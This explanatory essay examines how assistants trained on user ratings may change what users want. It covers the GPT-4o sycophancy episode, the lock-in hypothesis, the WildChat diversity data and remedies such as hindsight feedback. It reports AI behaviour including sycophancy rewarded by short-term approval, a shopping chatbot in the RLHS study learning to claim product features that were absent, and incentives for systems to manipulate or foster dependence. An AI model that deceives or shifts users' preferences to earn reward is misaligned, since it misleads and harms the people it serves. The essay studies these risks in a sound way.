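$$0.5v - 0.3(1-v) = 0.8v - 0.3$$

This becomes positive once $v$ exceeds 37.5%.

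OpenAI's offline evaluations before the release generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one of two versions, the small group who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

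The episode is good evidence that short-term approval can reinforce agreement in a commercial assistant within one round of training. It is uncertain how much the thumbs data contributed, because OpenAI published no comparison with the same update trained without that data. The episode isn't evidence that users had shifted, because people whose tastes had never changed could have given the same ratings, and the faulty version was in use for only about five days. OpenAI does not report training a successor on the ratings it collected.

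More than two years of ChatGPT may already have accustomed the people who gave the thumbs feedback to agreement, but OpenAI's posts contain no data that could test this. In the first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. The change over time could be that users tire of flattery or that they come to want more of it.

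### When GPT-4o went away

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and immediately cut off access to GPT-4o, which set off a large backlash, according to the technology newsletter Platformer. OpenAI later restored the model, and users protested again in February 2026 as the company prepared to retire it. Fortune (2026) quoted a user who wrote that any model could say "I love you" but that only GPT-4o had made them feel it. In a press release, #keep4o, a community campaigning to save the model, said that its users relied on GPT-4o for professional, creative and clinical stability, and rejected descriptions of the model as excessively flattering.

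Nobody could have been attached to GPT-4o before using it, so in a narrow sense the model did form this preference. The preference matters for retraining only if using the model changed how people judge other assistants' answers. The protests are compatible with such a change, but the protesters may instead have always liked warmth, as many people in the trials did from the first session, and finally found a model that provided it. People who had built routines around the model might also object to losing it even if they didn't especially like its manner.

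The protesters were also unrepresentative. Fortune describes them as a small group, and the people who campaign for a model are presumably those who liked it most. Their reaction is weak evidence of how a year of GPT-4o affected the average user.

OpenAI could learn more by comparing people who joined shortly before the August cut-off, and so began with GPT-4o, with those who joined shortly afterwards and began with GPT-5. If the two groups later judged the same warm reply differently, their first model would be a plausible cause, unless the publicity around GPT-5 had attracted a different kind of user.

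Fortune reports that OpenAI took feedback about GPT-4o's warmth into account when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users of the newer models can adjust warmth and enthusiasm themselves. GPT-4o's users therefore influenced later models, at least through OpenAI's own decisions and perhaps through ratings as well. No published measurement shows whether GPT-4o created some of the taste for warmth that these users expressed, but if it did, the model changed its users' preferences and those preferences then changed its successors.

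### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu and colleagues propose that people and language models that keep learning from each other will eventually settle on false beliefs and hold them with great confidence. They call this the lock-in hypothesis and support it with a mathematical model, the simulation of 100 people described earlier, and the WildChat logs.

In the mathematical model, one AI adviser and $N-1$ people estimate an unknown number. In each round, every person takes a new, noisy measurement and reads the adviser's latest estimate. Each person then combines their own evidence with the adviser's, weighting each by its precision, the inverse of its variance. The adviser combines everyone's estimates the same way. Let $\lambda_2$ be people's trust in the adviser and $\lambda_1$ its trust in each person. A trust of 0.1 means treating a claimed precision as if it were a tenth as large.

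People wrongly treat the adviser's estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier estimates. If $p_t$ is the precision that comes from an agent's own measurements, the precision claimed by a person, $h_t$, and by the adviser, $a_t$, develop as follows:

$$h_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + \lambda_2 a_t, \qquad a_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + (N-1)\lambda_1 h_t$$

Every two rounds, a person's confidence is passed to the adviser and back, multiplied by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's estimate converges to the truth if this product is at most 1, and that the probability of this is zero if the product is greater than 1. At 1.1, recycled confidence grows about 117-fold in 100 rounds, while real evidence grows only in proportion to the number of rounds, so early errors come to outweigh all later measurements. When the researchers simulated this case 15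 times, the group settled on a false value every time.

With 100 people, lock-in requires a trust of just over 0.1 in each direction. But the researchers acknowledge in a footnote that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the adviser divides a total trust of $c$ equally among the people, so that $\lambda_1 = c/(N-1)$, the condition for lock-in becomes $c\lambda_2 > 1$, which doesn't depend on the size of the group. If the adviser gives the whole group as much weight as its own evidence ($c = 1$), lock-in occurs only if people trust the adviser more than themselves.

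Lock-in occurs in this model even though nothing rewards the adviser for changing anyone's mind. A developer who treats April's ratings as independent evidence of what users want makes a similar mistake to the people in the model, because March's assistant influenced those ratings. The theorem does not apply directly to this case, though, because it concerns a quantity with a true value, and a preference for one style of answer has no true value.

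The simulation uses written opinions from a Reddit forum instead of numbers. On one topic, opinions began in two camps, averaging near the middle of a 0-to-1 scale, and had gathered around 0.9 after 200 rounds. Qiu and colleagues report the same pattern across eight runs. The simulated people received no new evidence about the topics, so they had no basis for correcting the adviser.

### Less varied messages after a new version

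The WildChat data contain 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over a year. Qiu and colleagues used language models to extract the concepts in each conversation and arranged them in a tree $\mathcal{T}$, with related concepts close together. Their main analysis uses the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion. They define the diversity of a set of concepts as

$$D = 1 - \frac{\log \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\mathcal{T}|/|\mathcal{T}_{uv}|\,\big]}{\log|\mathcal{T}|}$$

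where $u$ and $v$ are two concepts drawn at random from the set, $\mathcal{T}_{uv}$ is the smallest branch that contains both, and the bars count concepts. In a tree of 10,000 concepts, if every pair shares a branch of 100, the diversity is 0.5. It is 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are identical.

The researchers then tested whether the trend in diversity bent suddenly on the date the site switched to a new version of GPT. They reasoned that most other influences change gradually and should not cause a sudden bend. The downward bends reported earlier for the main measure were not equally robust. At the last GPT-3.5 switch, only two of six combinations of measure and data filter showed a significant downward bend.

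To allow for changes in the mix of users, Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for each user's identity, the date, the language and other factors. All six combinations showed lower diversity after more version switches, but only two results were significant (p = 0.030 and p = 0.035). The main measure had a p-value of 0.07. The researchers call these results moderate support. Neither significant result would remain significant after a strict correction for six tests, although such a correction is harsh when the measures overlap this much.

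Following the same accounts controls for turnover, but only among people who keep using the model. In another analysis, diversity fell with use among heavy users but rose among light ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that light users who find the model less helpful drop out, and that new users discover more uses over time. They also suggest that people may have divided their tasks between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, but doubt that this explains the different trends in moral and political concepts.

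Seasonal changes are usually gradual, but the end of a university term can change who uses a chatbot, and for what, within a week. One of the GPT-3.5 versions dates from mid-June.

A more basic difficulty is that any new version answers differently from the old one, so users may write differently whether or not the developer trained it on user feedback. A change in trend when the version changes could therefore show that models influence what people write, without showing that people's earlier influence on the model contributed. Testing the full loop would require comparing otherwise similar updates trained with and without recent user data. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't yet certain why diversity drops, and call for randomised trials. They suggest that companies could run these on their own chatbots, and that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies.

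### Choosing versions by usage

A developer who chooses between versions by usage lets credit pass between episodes, as Meta does with its social chatbots. Meta's week-long tests measure how regularly people use the chatbots ("breadth") and how heavily those people use them ("depth"), so for this choice the episode is a week long. OpenAI's A/B tests measure usage patterns as well as ratings.

How far such choices shift a trait depends on the number of candidates and how closely usage tracks the trait. Suppose a developer picks the most used of four candidates, and usage has a correlation of 0.3 with a tendency to make people dependent. If both are normally distributed among candidates, the winner will on average be about 1.03 standard deviations above the mean on usage, and therefore about 0.3 above the mean on that tendency. Over eight releases this could add up to 2.5 standard deviations,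 if each release keeps the earlier increases and the new candidates vary as much as before. The correlation is invented, and it could just as well be zero or negative.

Han and colleagues propose a milder kind of selection, which would block releases that their heart-reaction model predicts will lower the rate at which users give hearts. They suggest this because, across ten versions, the model's score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in that rate. A heart concerns only one reply, so this selects less directly for later behaviour.

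People may use a new version more because it does more, even if it hasn't changed them. When Nie and colleagues let people request images from Meta's chatbots, breadth rose by 1.7%, and images that the model sent unprompted contributed to a further 2.1% rise. Meta's results don't show whether its selection has favoured versions that shift users.

### Logs that could separate shift from turnover

A developer would need to record when each account joined and left, which version it used at each time, and how it rated replies. As in the experiment proposed earlier, users should also judge a fixed set of replies at intervals. The possible explanations then predict different patterns:

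| Explanation | Same accounts over time | New accounts each month | Random groups given different versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions shift their users | Judgements change | No change | Groups diverge |
| Different people join or leave | No change | Judgements may change | Groups diverge only if the versions drive away different people |
| News, seasons or rival products | Judgements change | Judgements change | No difference |

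The last column is the most informative, and developers already have most of what it requires. Nie and colleagues typically tested each version on 10% of traffic for a week. A developer could instead keep two random groups on different versions for six months, then move both to a third. If the groups still judged the fixed replies differently a month later, either the earlier versions had changed them or different kinds of people had left each group. To tell which, the developer could ask a random sample of those who left to judge the same replies.

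A staggered release is a cheaper way to run this test. The developer gives randomly chosen accounts a new version several months before the others, then compares the groups once everyone has it. Staggering by country would be less convincing, because an election or a school holiday might affect one country and not another.

About 0.1% of messages to Meta's assistant receive a heart. A developer using reactions alone would need about 39 million messages per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a lasting 2% relative difference in that rate at the 5% significance level, and more if the same people leave many of the hearts. OpenAI, which reported 500 million weekly users in April 2025, could collect that many. A university group would do better to recruit a panel and ask each member to judge many fixed replies.

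## Which remedies act on the incentive and which on the effect

Suppose a developer ran a staggered release and found that its assistant changes what users want. If credit already stops at the end of each conversation, there is no cross-episode incentive to remove. To reduce the effect, the developer would have to change what users experience or whose ratings it trains on.

Keeping episodes short would not help, because whatever pleases users today would still have side effects. In one of the recommender simulations described earlier, about half of the shift remained even when the recommender got no credit for later steps.

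### What a longer horizon changes

If short episodes hide the later costs of a behaviour, one could lengthen them. Carroll and colleagues find that a longer optimisation horizon, the period over which a system tries to maximise reward, affects the system's influence on users in three ways.

Training over a longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. A system trained over one step cannot learn a plan that takes ten steps, whether the plan is to teach someone a difficult concept or to manipulate her preferences.

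A longer horizon can also make influence worthwhile, because changing someone often lowers reward at first and raises it later. Theorem 1 in the paper covers a simplified world in which a person has two possible states, nothing happens by chance, and one action moves her permanently from her original state to an influenced one. If the system can get a higher long-run average reward per step from the influenced person than it ever could without influencing her, then every optimal policy influences her when the horizon is long enough.

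The theorem holds because influencing a user reduces reward once, while the gain keeps accumulating. If changing a user loses 2 points of reward and then adds 0.01 a day (both numbers invented), the gain offsets the loss after 200 days. Discounting can prevent this. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, the total gain is worth at most about 1 point, which is less than the loss. Real users can also change back or leave, but the theorem assumes they do neither.

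The third effect works in the opposite direction, because some harms show up only over a longer horizon. Clickbait is the standard example, and Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube successfully tested a longer horizon to reduce it. They also describe a hypothetical recommender for which the longer horizon removes clickbait but rewards getting users addicted.

The effects of lengthening the horizon can also alternate. In one constructed example, influence is impossible at a horizon of 1 step, unprofitable from 2 to 5, optimal from 6 to 15, and unprofitable again from 16 on. A developer who compared only two horizons could easily draw the wrong conclusion about a third.

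### Long-term satisfaction as a reward

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update in April 2025, OpenAI said it was revising how it used feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In August, it wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. According to The Decoder, the company's real test is whether people return to ChatGPT and feel they are making progress.

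Whether such a reward helps depends on why users are satisfied later. In the business plan example, counting the April rating widens agreement's lead over criticism from 0.2 to 0.3. But suppose the assistant agrees with the user, the plan fails, and she gives 0.5 in April instead of 0.9. Agreement then totals 1.3 and criticism 1.4, so training favours criticism.

The plan would deliberately create a cross-episode incentive. Unlike one-episode reward, this incentive could penalise behaviour that users come to regret, but it could also reward an assistant for making users easier to please. The hope is that the penalty for regretted behaviour outweighs the incentive's other effects.

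A change can raise a user's total satisfaction even if the user would reject it both before and after. Carroll and colleagues give an example of a person who initially rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, she rates them at 25 and 20. She prefers to be left alone in both states, but a system that maximises the sum of her ratings will keep influencing her until the last step, because she rates both options higher in the influenced state. A long-term satisfaction score would rise in the same way if a user became more generous with every rating.

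Return visits are ambiguous too. A student may come back because the assistant taught her to write, or because she can no longer write without it. Asking whether she feels she is making progress helps a little in telling these apart, but flattery could also lead her to say yes.

Keeping each episode to one reply would probably not avoid the new incentive if the reply is rewarded with a prediction of satisfaction months later. Carroll and colleagues show why, using recommenders that choose each item separately but rank items by a long-term measure, as YouTube did in 2016 with the time a user would spend watching in a session. Each retraining updates the predictions using results from the latest system, and the new system then picks whatever has the highest prediction. If the predictions are accurate enough, repeating this leads to the same policy that a long-horizon planner would choose. The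 effective horizon is therefore the longest one in the measure, and the premise that no credit passes between episodes fails. Accurate predictions are hard to get in practice, which would weaken the effect.

Cost and delay are more practical obstacles. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for users' well-being, points out that preference labels from a single session are cheap, whereas developers rarely measure longer-term outcomes and struggle to turn them into frequent training signals.

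### Rating after the consequences

Simulation could shorten the wait. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests feedback given after a simulated outcome. In the main experiment, a chatbot advises a shopper on three products, such as televisions. The chatbot can see all the features, but the shopper has to ask about them. She then buys one product or none. Under ordinary RLHF, she rates the service right after this decision. Under RLHS, a language model first simulates what happens next, and she learns whether her purchase has the feature she needed before rating the service.

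The shoppers in training were simulated too, by Llama-3.1-70B. True utility is 0 if the shopper buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks the required feature. Otherwise it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid. The researchers rescaled satisfaction to run from −1 to 1. For Llama-2-7B trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the averages were:

| When the shopper gives feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
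|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Hindsight removes most of the reward for this because the simulator uses the product's actual features, which the chatbot's claims cannot change. Even the smaller, less accurate simulator made true utility positive.

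Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people. Immediately after deciding, participants rated the two almost equally, giving 3.74 out of 5 to the version trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 to the one trained with hindsight. Once they knew whether their purchase met the requirement, they rated the immediate-feedback version 2.65 and the hindsight version 3.71, with regret rates of 64% and 23% respectively. This is good evidence that immediate ratings can fail to reflect harm that people recognise as soon as they see the result. However, the researchers assigned the shopping requirements, and participants read replies generated in advance.

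The method would probably not detect that a user's standards have changed. Liang and colleagues assume that the user's preferences are fixed, and they prove under that assumption that longer hindsight brings feedback closer to her true utility. Suppose a shopper wants a television with an 8K screen, and a chatbot persuades her that she never needed one. When she learns that her new television doesn't have one, she still gives it five stars, even though her utility is −1 by her original requirement.

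Simulating her future tastes as well as her purchases would not solve this, because the rating would then come from the person the chatbot had influenced, and the chatbot could earn reward by influencing her. Carroll and colleagues describe such objectives, which score everything by a person's final preferences, as "carte blanche" for influence. Hindsight corrects mistaken expectations about facts, so it acts mainly on the incentive to mislead someone before she rates. It reduces lasting shifts only if they result from such mistakes.

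### Changing the raters or refreshing their judgements

A developer could instead collect ratings from people who have never used the assistant. Changes in users' tastes would then not affect the reward model. Even if training gave credit across conversations, changing users would do little to increase reward, except by changing the prompts they send.

The users would still change. In the four-round example with unexposed raters, the share of users who prefer agreement rises from 55% to 60%, compared with 61% when the users do the rating.

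Using unexposed raters makes more difference where user shift would reverse the direction of training. In the variant that starts with 90% agreement, training on their ratings would lower agreement to 83% after three rounds, while training on users' own ratings would raise it to 93%. But 65% of users would by then prefer agreement, nearly as many as the 67% if users did the rating. The developer would be making the assistant more critical for people who increasingly want agreement, and might lose some of them to a rival.

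Finding new raters for every round is expensive, and most people will already have used some other assistant. A fixed panel is cheaper and makes ratings from different rounds comparable, but its members gain practice and read the model's output all year. Both kinds of rater also know less about what a particular user needs than that user does. No published study appears to have compared training on unexposed raters or a fixed panel with training on an assistant's own users.

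After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned an opt-in "alpha" phase in which interested users would try some models before release. These volunteers would probably be keen users, and so among the people most exposed to the models, which would make them very different from a fixed panel. OpenAI's expert testers are closer to one, since they judge models partly by the Model Spec, the company's written guidelines for model behaviour. Using the models doesn't change those guidelines, although it might change the people who apply them.

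Fixing the standard has its own danger, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. They imagine a therapy chatbot trained on a model of what its user, Charlie, wanted at the start. If Charlie endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought then, the chatbot will keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

Carroll and colleagues warn that refitting the reward model to Charlie's latest judgements may not be enough, because a person who has been locked in may ask to stay as he is. In their example, Bob has been converted to conspiracy theories and now wants more of them. A refitted reward model will reflect this preference accurately, and the next version of the system will give him more of them.

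Refreshing the reward model therefore works for shifts that people dislike, such as disillusionment with clickbait, but not for shifts that they endorse. A developer who kept the old reward model could score the same replies with both models and see where they disagree, but would not learn from this which one to trust.

### Which shifts to allow

Some user shifts are welcome, such as when an assistant explains a common statistical error and the user becomes less impressed by confident answers. A remedy that kept users' preferences fixed would prevent these shifts.

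Carroll and colleagues propose a test that permits some influence. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if the person would rank it at least as high as doing nothing under every preference they could come to have. In their example, Taylor cannot decide between becoming a cook and a teacher. Whether Taylor becomes a cook, becomes a teacher or is still undecided, Taylor would consider either career better than remaining stuck, so the assistant may encourage one.

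The test is strict because it gives each of these possible selves a veto. Often, as with Bob, only inaction passes. Even presenting a good argument might fail, if the user who has not yet heard it would rather keep her opinion. Manipulation may also have produced the views of some of these selves, and it is odd to let those selves block anything.

Giving authority to the user's preferences at one point in time instead is no easier. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to order some anyway. Either request could be the right one to honour. They also observe that the same mathematics can describe objectionable influence in one story and desirable influence in another, so the pattern of ratings alone may not show which kind has occurred.

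How the change came about seems a better guide. A developer can check whether the assistant gave reasons the user could examine, and whether it hid anything or made false claims. This would distinguish the statistics lesson from Bob's conversion fairly well. It helps less when a user develops a taste for agreement from many honest compliments, because no single reply is at fault. In such cases, the developer might ask people in advance which changes they would accept. Carroll and colleagues suggest a similar formal approach, in which a person's preferences rank both the assistant's actions and changes in the preferences themselves.

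The table includes the remedies from earlier sections. For the incentive, it assumes that everything else about the training stays the same.

| Remedy | Cross-episode incentive | Effect on users | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short episodes | Removes it | Leaves side effects of whatever pleases now | Hides delayed harm from training |
| Long-term satisfaction as reward | Creates one | May reduce shifts that users regret and increase those that make them easier to please | Slow, sparse data |
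| Hindsight feedback | Adds none if simulated tastes stay fixed; removes much of the reward for misleading the rater | Reduces harm from false expectations, not changes of standards | Needs a credible simulation |
| Unexposed raters | Removes most of it | Users still shift, but their new tastes no longer steer training | Recruitment; less satisfied users |
| Fixed panel | Removes most of it | As with unexposed raters, if the panel itself stays the same | Practice effects; outdated standards |
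| Refreshed reward model | No change | Corrects shifts that people dislike and follows those they endorse | New ratings every round |
| Context swapping | Weakens the one that selection among versions creates | Leaves ordinary drift | Needs comparable groups of users |
| Penalty on shifts | Can create one to keep users as they are | Reduces shift directly, most of all with a long horizon | Needs an estimate of users without the assistant; also penalises good arguments |
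| Reference data, a penalty toward the original model, or restarting from its weights | No change | Limits how far the model moves, and so what users meet | Preserves the original model's habits, good or bad |
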